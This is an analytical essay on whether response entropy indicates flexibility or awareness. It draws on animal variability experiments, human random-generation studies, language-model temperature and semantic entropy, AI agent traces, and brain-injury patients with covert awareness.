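Their most important experiment tested whether the pigeons varied only because they sometimes went without food, which is known to make behaviour more varied. As described in *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012), the pigeons first worked on lag 50. In the next condition, called a yoked control, each pigeon still had to peck eight times per trial, but it received food on the same trials as before, whether or not it varied its sequence. The pigeons' sequences became markedly more repetitive, then more varied again when lag 50 returned. The supply of food had not changed, so irregular food alone could not explain the variety.

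Animals also learn when to vary. Page and Neuringer's pigeons learned to vary their pecks when the keys were one colour and to repeat a single sequence, left-right-right-left-left, when the keys were another. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the pigeons changed their behaviour to match. Denney and Neuringer gave 20 rats one signal when they had to vary and another in a yoked condition. The rats' U-values were much higher under the first signal. Without the signals, the rats mixed high and low variety throughout the session. The signals affected how varied the rats' responses were, even if they did little to help predict the next sequence.

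People can learn to control precisely how their behaviour varies without the kind of awareness they can report. Ross and Neuringer told participants to earn points by drawing rectangles on a screen, and gave no other instructions. One group earned points for varying the position and shape of the rectangles while keeping their size about the same. A second group had to repeat position and vary shape and size, and a third had to repeat shape and vary position and size. All three groups learned what to vary and what to repeat, but many participants could not identify the rule.

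### Teaching people to pass tests of randomness

Psychologists had long found that people fail when asked to behave randomly, and many concluded that people can't do it. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, suspected that they failed because nobody had taught them. He compared the earlier experiments to handing a violin to people who had only heard one on the radio and asking them to play a Beethoven concerto.

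In his main experiment, four high-school students typed 0s and 1s in trials of 100 digits, with instructions to behave like a tossed coin. A computer used ten statistics to compare 60 trials from each student with 1,000 from a random number generator. These included the percentage of 0s, the number of switches between digits and of runs of various lengths, and how evenly the student used the four possible pairs of digits. Two of the statistics compared each trial with earlier ones, which would expose a student who had memorised one good sequence. Three students failed all ten tests and the fourth failed eight.

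The students then saw a table after each trial comparing their scores with the generator's. They would get two days off with pay for passing all ten tests, which took them between 848 and 1,771 trials. A stricter test showed that they were still producing too many extreme scores, so Neuringer added feedback on those. After another 203 to 1,143 trials, all four students passed both versions of all ten tests.

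He also applied eight tests on which the students had received no feedback. Two students passed all eight and the other two passed six. But when he joined each student's last 60 trials into one series of 6,000 digits, all four failed the tests that examined groups of four or five digits, or digits four or five places apart. The students had learned to avoid the patterns their feedback measured, but some longer patterns remained. An observer who counted only single digits and pairs would have missed them, as with the 16-press routine described earlier.

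In an earlier experiment with only five statistics, seven undergraduates learned to pass in 166 to 483 trials. After the feedback stopped, two of them still passed all five tests, and the average number of failed tests was one, compared with four before training. The skill partly survived without feedback, which is consistent with the idea that people can learn to behave randomly.

Nergaard and Holth accept that the students learned something but doubt that reward for variability taught them. In the first experiment, the experimenter kept suggesting ways to improve. In the second, he gave less advice but still described each statistic and how different patterns would affect it. The feedback may have worked as instructions, which an experimenter cannot give a pigeon.

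### A random generator or a balance of rewards?

Neuringer proposes that people have an internal source of variability, which learning can adjust to suit the task. If he is right, someone who knew a person's genes, history and surroundings could predict when the person would vary and which responses they would choose from, but not which response would come next. Neuringer and Jensen apply similar reasoning to animals, arguing that reward can act on variability directly, as it does on the force or rate of a rat's lever presses.

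Machado and Barba offer an explanation that needs no generator. Under a lag schedule, a sequence that has just earned food cannot earn more for a while, so the animal becomes less likely to repeat it. A sequence the animal has not produced for some time is more likely to earn food, and becomes stronger when it does. The animal never settles on one sequence because the strongest responses keep weakening while the weakest gain strength. In their view, variety is a by-product of reward and extinction acting on individual responses. Nergaard and Holth favour this account and call the main cause "direct extinction of repetition".

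They argue that the yoked control does not rule out the second explanation, although it looks like strong evidence for the first. The control matches the overall supply of food but not the consequences of repeating a sequence. A yoked pigeon can peck the same sequence on every trial and still be fed some of the time, whereas a pigeon that did this under lag 50 would get nothing. This objection is sound, and it is difficult to see how to design a better control, because withholding food whenever a yoked pigeon repeated a recent sequence would put it back on a lag schedule.

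Pigeons sometimes earn food on every trial of a session, as some of Page and Neuringer's did with eight pecks under lag 5. This finding is more difficult for Nergaard and Holth to explain, because no sequence goes unrewarded in such a session, so extinction cannot be maintaining the variety at that point. They reply that the pigeons may have learned a fixed rotation. Abreu-Rodrigues and colleagues found such routines with four-peck sequences under lag 1 and lag 5, but not under lag 10.

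However, the pigeons need not have used a routine. With eight pecks and lag 5, a pigeon pecking at random would succeed on 98% of trials, and on every trial in more than a third of 50-trial sessions. If pigeons do peck at random on such an easy schedule, they meet very little extinction once they have learned to vary, so its effect would have to come mostly early in training.

The order of the responses gives Nergaard and Holth better evidence. Neuringer found that after earning food, a rat tended to begin its next sequence on the lever it had just pressed, whereas after a timeout it tended to switch levers. In a later experiment, animals were also more likely to repeat a whole sequence if it had just earned food. These patterns would not appear if responses were independent of what came before, and they can't be seen in a U-value calculated over a whole session.

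Neuringer and Jensen agree that reward also encourages repetition, and describe an experiment in which it had both effects at once. One group of rats had to repeat their sequences and another had to vary them, and both needed four correct sequences to earn food. As the rats got closer to earning the food, the first group became more accurate and the second less accurate, because both groups repeated themselves more. Neuringer and Jensen compare this to rewarding a hungry pigeon for standing still, which is difficult because the food excites it. Nergaard and Holth think the same result is a reason to doubt that variability is like other features of behaviour, which normally meet the requirement more closely as the reward approaches.

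They also point out that pigeons usually find long sequences harder to learn than short ones, but do better with long ones on variability schedules. Random pecking would also do better with longer sequences, so this result doesn't count against the idea that the pigeons peck at random.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a response. Nergaard and Holth doubt that pigeons treat a sequence of four or eight pecks as one unit, and suggest that reward may act on single pecks or pairs. If so, a researcher who counts whole sequences could mistake an orderly process for a random one. They recommend using clearly different actions, so an observer can see whether an animal repeats a rewarded action and then abandons it when the reward stops.

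### When forgetting helps

A pause between responses makes animals' responses more varied, and researchers on both sides have to explain why. Morris required pigeons to make sequences of four pecks that differed from their previous two sequences. Fewer than 32% of their sequences met this requirement when they could peck freely, but about 75% did when the lights went out for two seconds after each peck. Random pecking would have met it 88% of the time.

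Neuringer found a similar effect in rats that had to vary their lever presses. Variety rose sharply when he increased the pause from zero to one second, but only slightly when he increased it further, to 20 seconds.

One explanation is that the pause weakens the animal's memory of its last response, which interferes with random behaviour. Another is that the pause breaks up the rapid bursts in which pigeons tend to peck one key. The second seems to fit the timing better, because we might expect a fading memory to have more of its effect at longer pauses. But Nergaard and Holth note that the second explanation is less convincing for rats pressing levers, and conclude that the cause is still unclear.

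Alcohol disrupts animals that have to repeat a sequence but has no significant effect on behaviour that is already random-like. Delaying the reward has a similar effect. In an experiment by Odum and colleagues, longer delays made animals worse at producing a set sequence, usually right-right-left-left, but typically did not affect the performance of animals rewarded for varying.

Neuringer and Jensen interpret such findings as evidence that random-like behaviour doesn't rely on memory for earlier responses. However, some of the difference would arise even if varying were an ordinary skill, because errors disrupt a fixed sequence more than they disrupt random responding. If an animal gets each press wrong 10% of the time, it completes a sequence of four correctly only 66% of the time. The same errors would leave a series of random presses just as random. An animal that varies under alcohol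 may therefore be coping well, or it may be making errors that don't reduce its variability.

In either case, these results undermine the idea that higher entropy requires a more capable mind. An animal has to keep track of its place in the sequence to repeat left-right-right-left-left, but it can press at random without knowing what it has just done.

*Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task* tests this idea more directly. Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) trained mice to move between three locations for rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain. A mouse could not earn two rewards in a row at the same location, so it always had to choose between the other two. During training every location gave a reward, and the mice mostly ran in circles.

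The researchers then made reward depend on Lempel-Ziv complexity, the count of distinct patterns in a sequence. Before each move, a computer added each of the two options to the mouse's last nine choices and calculated the complexity of the result. It rewarded the option that made the sequence more complex, or either one if they were equal. A mouse that kept circling would earn nothing. One that chose at random would be rewarded 75% of the time, and one that memorised a suitable sequence could be rewarded every time.

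The mice improved over the first few sessions and then levelled off close to 75%. By the tenth session, about two-thirds of their sequences were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. They still preferred going forward and turned back on only 30% of moves, which gives about 0.88 bits of entropy per choice, out of a possible 1 bit. The direction of a move depended on the direction of the one before, but taking earlier moves into account did not improve predictions.

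Belkaid and colleagues fitted a learning model to the data and found that increasing randomness explained the improvement better than learning to repeat rewarded sequences. The best version of the model had a memory of three previous locations, but it was only slightly better than versions with less memory. Whether a mouse was rewarded had no detectable effect on its next move. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on moment-to-moment reward and extinction, although slower extinction of the circling habit could still have started the change.

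Next, the researchers changed the rule so that every location gave a reward 75% of the time, whatever the mouse had done before. Circling would now have earned as many rewards as varying, with less effort, but the mice went on varying. Other mice, which had gone straight from training to the 75% rule, mostly kept circling. The high-entropy mice were therefore not flexible in the sense of changing their behaviour to suit new circumstances. However, they were earning rewards at about the same rate as before, so they had little sign that anything had changed.

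### Why people find randomness difficult

People find it hard to behave randomly, even though doing so needs so little memory. In a random series of digits, about one in ten should be the same as the digit before, but *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* reports that people strongly avoid such repeats. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* reports that they also tend to reuse particular pairs of numbers. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* discusses people's tendency to alternate between heads and tails too often when they imitate coin tosses.

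The direction of the bias depends on the task. Neuringer's undergraduates at first alternated too little, and he suggests this was because they could easily press one key several times in quick succession.

People depart from randomness even when nobody asks them to be random. Rowe, Hughes and Nimmo-Smith (2010), in *Action selection*, had 20 adults press any of four buttons, with instructions to make a fresh choice each time. The researchers calculated a normalised entropy for pairs of successive presses. The participants averaged 0.61, while computer-generated random sequences of the same length averaged 0.84. (Even the random sequences scored below 1 because they were short.)

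These participants repeated the same finger 93% as often as chance would predict, compared with about 10% in an earlier study. Rowe and colleagues had avoided asking participants to respond randomly, because that instruction can make people monitor their choices more and constrain their next choice.

Monitoring takes effort. *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* describes research which found that, to produce random sequences, people hold back habitual responses, keep recent choices in working memory and update their strategy as they go. *Randomness as a behavioral marker of attentional control* found in two groups of participants that the sequences people produced during an attention-training exercise were less random than those they produced in a control condition. The researchers suggest that the exercise used up attention that people need to avoid falling into patterns.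 Damage to the frontal lobes also makes people worse at producing random sequences.

The animal and human results are compatible if there is more than one way to produce varied responses. A person who tries to be random may compare each choice with the last few and with an idea of what randomness looks like. This takes memory and attention, and the idea may be wrong. A process that ignores earlier responses avoids both problems. Neuringer's students may have moved from the first method to the second as they practised, but his tests measured only their sequences, not how they produced them.

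When a person is trying to respond randomly, high entropy is some evidence that they are concentrating, because people are usually less random when distracted. It is much weaker evidence of concentration in a pigeon, since a two-second blackout between pecks can make the bird's behaviour far more varied.

### Unpredictability against an opponent

Outside the laboratory, being unpredictable can keep an animal alive. Neuringer and Jensen describe how a hare chased by a fox mixes left turns, right turns and straight runs so that the fox cannot anticipate its next move. The direction of the turns is random, but the decision to start turning depends on the situation, since prey may simply run away when the predator is still at a distance.

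Researchers study this kind of contest with a game called matching pennies. Two players each choose left or right, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If a player chooses left 80% of the time and the opponent notices, the opponent can play against left on every turn, and the player will win only 20% of the time. A player who chooses each side at random with equal probability wins half the time, whatever the opponent does. To win more than half the time, the player has to find a pattern in the opponent's choices.

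In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, mice played against a computer. A mouse with its head held still heard a short tone and then had two seconds to lick a spout on the left or the right. It received water only if the computer had chosen the same side. The computer used its record of all the mouse's choices and rewards in that session to predict the next lick, and chose the other side. If the mouse favoured one spout, alternated between them or kept returning to the one that had last given water, the computer could exploit the habit.

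The mice also had to learn not to lick before the tone, and took about four weeks on average to follow the timing. A mouse that did the task perfectly would therefore choose where to lick unpredictably but always lick at the right time. The best-trained mice would have the lowest entropy if it were calculated from the timing of their licks.

*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (2018) analyses more than 268,000 choices by three monkeys playing the same game against two computer programs. One program tested a set of hypotheses about each monkey's biases to predict its next choice. The monkeys also faced a third program that chose at random. Against this program, a monkey would win half the time even if it always picked the same target, so high entropy would bring no benefit.

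People can choose a rule unpredictably and still follow it exactly. In one version of the game in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, one player is a fox and the other a rabbit. Each turn, both choose one of two rules, "freeze", which leaves a circle where it is, or "run", which moves it to the other end of a frame. The fox wins if they choose the same rule. A good player therefore chooses the rule unpredictably, then presses the one key that fits both the rule and the circle's position. The entropy of the key presses would be high, but an observer who knew the rule and the position could predict each one with certainty.

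Researchers who use these games sometimes treat unpredictability as flexibility. *Cannabis use is associated with sexually dimorphic changes in executive control* uses response entropy in matching pennies as its measure of "cognitive flexibility". The best strategy against the game's computer opponent is to choose unpredictably and win half the time, which a player could do perfectly by tossing a coin. The experiment also measures how often people repeat a choice after winning and change it after losing. The computer can exploit both habits, so players should learn to suppress them during the session. A decline in these habits would be better evidence of flexibility than high entropy alone, because coin tosses would show no such decline.

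## Measuring language models and AI agents

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read these probabilities, whereas someone watching a rat has to estimate the probabilities of its responses from a limited number of lever presses. But the person running the model can also change the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, with a single setting.

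### Temperature

The model first gives each possible token a score. The software divides the score by a number called the temperature, T, raises e to the power of the result, and divides by the total for all the tokens:

p = e^(score / T) / Σ e^(score / T)

Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers, A to D, with scores of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, raising e to each score gives about 4, 2, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 8, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the same as for the rat with four levers. The table shows what happens at other temperatures.

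| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | U-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

The scores depend on the model's training and the question, and the temperature is applied to them only afterwards. The model's knowledge and its ranking of the answers are therefore the same in all three rows. If A is correct, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts the model's success rate from 73% to 37%. If B is correct, the same change raises the success rate from 18% to 26%, because the model's top-ranked answer is wrong and is chosen less often.

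The sensitivity parameter in the grackle model corresponds exactly to 1 divided by a language model's temperature. Lukas and colleagues had to infer each bird's sensitivity from its choices, but an experimenter can often set a language model's temperature directly.

Some commercial models no longer let users change the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, warns in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user reports, quoting an error message, that one version of GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature of 1. Researchers can still collect repeated answers from such models, but they can't test how much of the variation is due to temperature.

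### Entropy over words and entropy over meanings

Language also makes it harder to choose response categories. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times and gets "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital is Paris" three times. Counting each wording as a separate response gives an entropy of 1.57 bits, but grouping the answers by meaning gives zero.

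In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a method for grouping answers by meaning. They collected ten answers to each question and used a second model to check which answers implied each other. Two answers went into the same group if the implication held in both directions. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups.

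Semantic entropy is meant to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as when a model names different targets for the same cancer drug on different attempts. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, it scored 0.790 at identifying wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. These scores are the probability that the method assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

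In this research, high entropy is a bad sign because it suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. This is because semantic entropy is calculated from answers to the same question, so it corresponds to the conditional entropy, H(R|S), not to H(R). A model that answers geography questions correctly gives many different answers over a list of countries but only one for each country.

The grouping of answers is still the weak point. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested the tools that researchers use to compare answers. A general-purpose tool for comparing sentences gave pairs of contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91, out of a maximum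 of 1. A tool for checking implication gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length.

Hoche and colleagues trained a model to replace the checks of whether answers imply each other. They trained it on answers that another model had marked as right or wrong, assuming that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. The replacement improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version scored 0.76 on average, against 0.68 for the best older method. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also avoids these checks. It represents each answer as a point in space and groups answers that are close together.

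Small samples limit semantic entropy too. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives its range for five answers as 0 to 2.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 5. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by the logarithm of the number of answers collected, to make scores based on different numbers of answers comparable. The resulting scores all fall between 0 and 1 but are still not comparable, because a model equally likely to give either of two answers would score about 0.36 on average with five samples and about 0.22 with twenty.

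### Consistent answers that are wrong

A model with low semantic entropy gives consistent answers, but those answers can still be wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat confidently. Semantic entropy scored 0.58, barely better than guessing.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a more extreme result from Tan and colleagues, who collected fifteen answers to each question. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting errors that varied between attempts, but 0.46 at detecting errors that were the same every time. The second score was almost certain to be no better than chance, because an error repeated in all fifteen answers has zero entropy, and no correct answer can have lower entropy than that.

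Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes this problem worse. The Qwen3 models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this on or off without changing anything else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the smaller model's rate of matching rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so their entropy could fall both because more answers were correct and because the wrong answers were more alike.

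AI agents can make similar mistakes each time they attempt a task. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web or editing files. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four agents five attempts at fixing each of 50 programming bugs. The agent based on GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the tests. On 19 bugs, all five of its fixes failed, and the failed fixes for the same bug were much more alike than fixes for different bugs.

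The most successful agent, based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, solved 65% and had the least similar fixes from one attempt to the next. (Mehta's text calls it the most consistent on this measure, but a higher score means more similar fixes, and Claude's score is the lowest.) This doesn't show that variety is a sign of skill, since the agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most similar fixes and still solved more than GPT-5's, 50%. All four models are now behind the best available.

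Mehta also ran a test that is closer to the definition of behavioural flexibility. Mehta fixed the bugs, then gave the agents the same bug reports. An agent that responded to its circumstances would have checked the code and left it alone. Every agent edited the already correct code in at least 60% of its runs.

### How training narrows a model's answers

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage, called post-training, usually makes the answers less varied.

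*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measures the effect exactly by calculating the probability that models give each number when they choose one from a range. For the numbers 1 to 30, the base model with the most even distribution had a U-value of about 0.99. Instruction training lowered the entropy in every pair of models tested, sometimes so far that the model always chose the same number. The favourite number differed between models, and the base model's choices did not predict it.

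*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction training and lowering the temperature both reduce entropy but also make the model worse at predicting real text.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), researchers had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and calculated entropy over features such as setting. Instruction-trained models wrote much less varied stories than base models, and the larger ones generally wrote less varied stories than the smaller ones. Ranking these models by entropy would therefore tend to put the smallest, least trained ones first.

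In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of output diversity through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The two fully trained models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety of meaning. The effective number of different answers, out of 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

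The trained models' variety of wording stayed the same or increased. In creative writing, one model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that training had made this model more varied. Although the trained models' stories were more alike, an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

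Some of the lost variety was just mistakes that the trained models no longer made. Karouzos and colleagues separated this from real narrowing by repeating the measurement on correct answers only. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but in one programming test less than 10% did, because nearly all of the loss there came from making fewer errors.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that turning off reasoning did not bring the variety back, which seems to conflict with Althoubi's finding that models give more distinct answers with reasoning off. The results may differ because Althoubi counted distinct final answers, while Karouzos and colleagues compared whole answers with a general-purpose sentence tool of the kind that Hoche and colleagues found can miss contradictions. Using a second measure, Karouzos and colleagues did find more disagreement among answers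 to mathematics problems with reasoning off.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

One recent experiment links low entropy to a kind of self-recognition. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five instruction-trained models their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions as it processed the text. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was almost absent in the smallest models tested and reached 0.14 to 0.58 bits in the largest. The base version of Llama 3.1, one of the large models, did not show it.

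G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model implicitly recognising its own text. They traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When they increased this signal, the model's entropy rose.

The instruction-trained models also settled on a topic early. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the trained model chose from far fewer foods in 50 attempts than the base model did. When the researchers started its answer with a different food, its entropy rose, as if this had disrupted a planned answer.

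If a model's recognition of its own output counts as a form of functional awareness, awareness is associated with lower entropy in these models. But familiarity alone might explain the effect. A model's own text is predictable to it, and even in the base model, a run of predictable tokens made the next one more predictable. G. and Lindsey tested only simple prompts and models well behind the current best.

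### Varied comments on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, shows that variety can reveal little about responsiveness. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, analysed about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026.

To measure how much each agent varied its comments, they took 30 random pairs of its comments and compressed each pair together, as one would zip a file. If the second comment repeats the first, the pair takes up little more space than one comment, and the distance between them is close to 0. If the comments have nothing in common, it is close to 1. The average distance was at least 0.8 for 67.5% of agents, which Shekkizhar and Earle count as highly varied. Only 3.6% scored below 0.5. (They give the number of agents as 8,452 in the text but 5,000 in the caption of the accompanying chart.)

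They also calculated the Shannon entropy of each agent's words. The median was 8.36 bits, as unpredictable as a random choice among about 330 equally likely words. This figure depends heavily on how much each agent wrote. The median comment was 22 tokens long, so an agent with ten comments of that length could not have scored more than 7.8 bits, however varied its vocabulary.

Next, they tested whether the comments were related to the posts. For about 50,000 comments, they measured the overlap in content words with the post each one answered, leaving out common words such as "the". They then subtracted the average overlap with ten random posts, which serves the same purpose as a shuffled control. By this measure, 65% of comments shared no distinguishing content words with their post.

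A comment can be relevant without repeating any of the post's words, so Shekkizhar and Earle also compared meanings. Of the comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were still noticeably closer in meaning to it than to random posts. The 65% figure therefore overstates how many comments were irrelevant, but most of the comments without shared words were generic on both measures.

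Finally, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 2,000 comments into six categories. It rated 13% as substantive and another 12% as on-topic but adding little, so only about a quarter engaged with the post's subject. It classed 28% as spam, 22% as unrelated to the post, 17% as promotion of the agent's own projects, and 8% as generic praise or agreement.

The comments averaged 1.85 out of 5 for how specifically they addressed the post. These figures do not describe Moltbook as a whole, because the researchers chose fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative word overlap. The judge may also have misclassified some comments, since a second model put only two-thirds of a smaller sample in the same categories.

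The variety result is less reliable than the relevance result. Shekkizhar and Earle decided against using compression to compare comments with posts because it is unreliable for short texts, but they used it to measure variety in comments that were just as short. They also had no access to the agents' instructions. An agent that posts advertisements everywhere may be doing what its owner asked, so its irrelevant comments may be weak evidence of what the underlying model can do.

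The site's format matters too. Only 5% of comments were replies to other comments, but these were more relevant. Among the replies, 27% shared no content words with the comment they answered, while 56% of comments on posts shared none with the post. Replies might be more relevant because replying directly encourages engagement, or because more capable agents are more likely to reply.

### Entropy in agent traces

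Developers who run agents usually keep a trace, a record of each step the agent took. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes calculating several entropies from these traces. Action entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its steps over different types of action, and tool entropy does the same for the tools it uses. Trajectory entropy treats the whole sequence of steps as one response, and outcome entropy measures how much the results vary. The framework also includes information gain, the fall in an agent's uncertainty as it gathers evidence, but this requires the agent to report probabilities for its hypotheses.

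Arigbabu tried the framework on an agent that writes study plans. The agent assessed the learner, chose modules, built a weekly schedule, designed assessments and wrote the answer, always in that order. Each action made up a fifth of the steps, so the action entropy was log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, even though the agent, like the cycler, followed a fixed routine. The trajectory entropy was zero because every run followed the same sequence.

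This was a small demonstration, with three tasks each run once in each of two software frameworks. The frameworks had identical entropies, but Arigbabu warns that this does not show they behaved identically, because both sets of records used the same five categories. More detailed categories, such as the content of each step, might have revealed differences.

In a larger set of artificial traces, more varied sequences were not always more successful. A simulated agent that could search and run code had a trajectory entropy of 1.89 bits and succeeded in 61% of runs, while one that could only search had an entropy of 1.53 bits and succeeded in 72%. Arigbabu constructed these traces to test the calculations, so they are not evidence about real agents.

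Arigbabu calls the measures "descriptive rather than normative", meaning that they describe behaviour without grading it. Low action entropy might reflect focus or rigidity, and high action entropy might reflect exploration or indecision. A sudden change in entropy is a reason to read the trace. Arigbabu considers moderate trajectory entropy generally desirable when it is combined with low outcome entropy and a high success rate, since the agent can then change its method and still get the right result.

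In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ask, as a question for future research, whether "behavioral entropy" could become a general measure of how unpredictable AI agents are. They do not give a formula for it, but they suggest developing standard tests to measure it and to separate its causes, such as ambiguous instructions, confusion about the agent's role and changes in its surroundings.

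They also link the measure to how stable and trustworthy an agent is, so they would usually treat high entropy as a warning rather than a sign of flexibility. To avoid penalising agents that adapt well to different circumstances, the tests would have to measure variation within situations separately from variation between them.

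## What response entropy can say about awareness

Anyone who infers awareness from a high entropy score is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The system has high response entropy.
2. A system with high response entropy is behaviourally flexible.
3. A behaviourally flexible system has functional awareness.
4. A system with functional awareness has felt awareness.

If the first three are true, the system has functional awareness. If all four are true, it also has felt awareness.

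An observer can check premise 1 by measurement, and premise 3 is reasonable for flexibility that depends on learning. Premise 4, the step from functional to felt awareness, is disputed, but the dispute matters little here because both conclusions depend on premise 2, which is false.

High response entropy does not establish awareness. A random number generator that picks from 1 to 4 with equal probability has the maximum U-value and entropy rate, but it registers nothing about its surroundings and pursues no goal, so it has no functional awareness. (A software generator stores a number from which it calculates the next one, but it does not use that number to achieve anything.) Nobody can prove in the same way that the generator lacks felt awareness, but its score is no reason to think it has any, because a four-sided die would score the same.

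Replacing "high response entropy" with "responses that depend on the situation" improves the premise, but the premise is still false. A vending machine delivers the item that matches the button pressed, so the button accounts for all the entropy of its deliveries, yet the machine cannot change its behaviour when circumstances change.

### Aware patients who do not respond

Low response entropy does not prove that a person lacks awareness. Suppose a doctor asks a patient with a severe brain injury twenty times to open and close a hand, and the patient never moves. The doctor records the same response every time, so the entropy is zero. Yet some of these patients are following the instruction in their heads.

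*Consensus on covert awareness* (2025) traces the discovery of covert awareness to 2006, when researchers asked a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. Patients with this diagnosis are awake but show no sign of awareness, yet her brain activity resembled that of healthy people imagining the same thing. In a later study of 54 patients, five could do the task, and one patient used two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about their own life.

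The largest recent study is by Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. They collected data on 353 adults at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and a test of command-following with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. About a third had both functional MRI and EEG. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain tests.

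The Harvard Gazette's *Study detects 'hidden consciousness' in brain injury patients* (2024) describes a typical task in which patients heard an instruction to imagine opening and closing a hand and, 15 to 30 seconds later, an instruction to stop. To test positive, a patient had to keep following the instructions over several minutes. The tests looked for activity that followed the commands and did not measure how varied that activity was.

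Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in at least one brain test. Some of the 241 showed other behaviour, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The other 140 were diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state, so doctors had classed them as unconscious. The published percentages imply that about 28 of these 140 (20%) followed commands in at least one brain test.

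The brain tests also missed many patients who followed commands at the bedside, with only 43 of 112 (38%) testing positive. Bodien and colleagues suggest this is because the imagery tasks demand more memory and attention than a simple bedside command, and because the analyses are deliberately strict. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

The 25% figure is imprecise. The share of positive results ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, and the two kinds of brain test agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Of the 60 patients with positive results, 60% had taken both tests. This may be because a second test can detect awareness that the first missed, but it also adds another chance of a false positive.

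False alarms are a problem with EEG. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, applied ten published analyses to recordings of patients who had received no study commands. Every positive result therefore had to be false, as with a shuffled control. Three of the analyses gave positive results for 14% to 23% of patients, and the other seven for 7% or fewer.

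Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the analyses from published descriptions, and a second attempt at two of them gave quite different rates. One of the three problematic analyses compares EEG frequencies. Some of Bodien and colleagues' centres also did this, so some of their 60 patients may be false positives. The fault seems fixable, since correcting that analysis cut its false positives from 23% to 0.8% in new patients, and the corrected version still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients imagined moving.

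One genuine case is enough for a counterexample, though, and a patient who answers questions is hard to explain as a false alarm. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) reports that unresponsive intensive care patients could control a computer tone through standard EEG.

These patients meet the definition of functional awareness because they have to understand an instruction, remember it and act on it. This goes beyond the brain responses to speech that, according to *Can she hear me?* (2026), researchers had already observed in 2005. The case for felt awareness is less direct. It relies on the patients being human and on reports of experience from other humans who can do these things.

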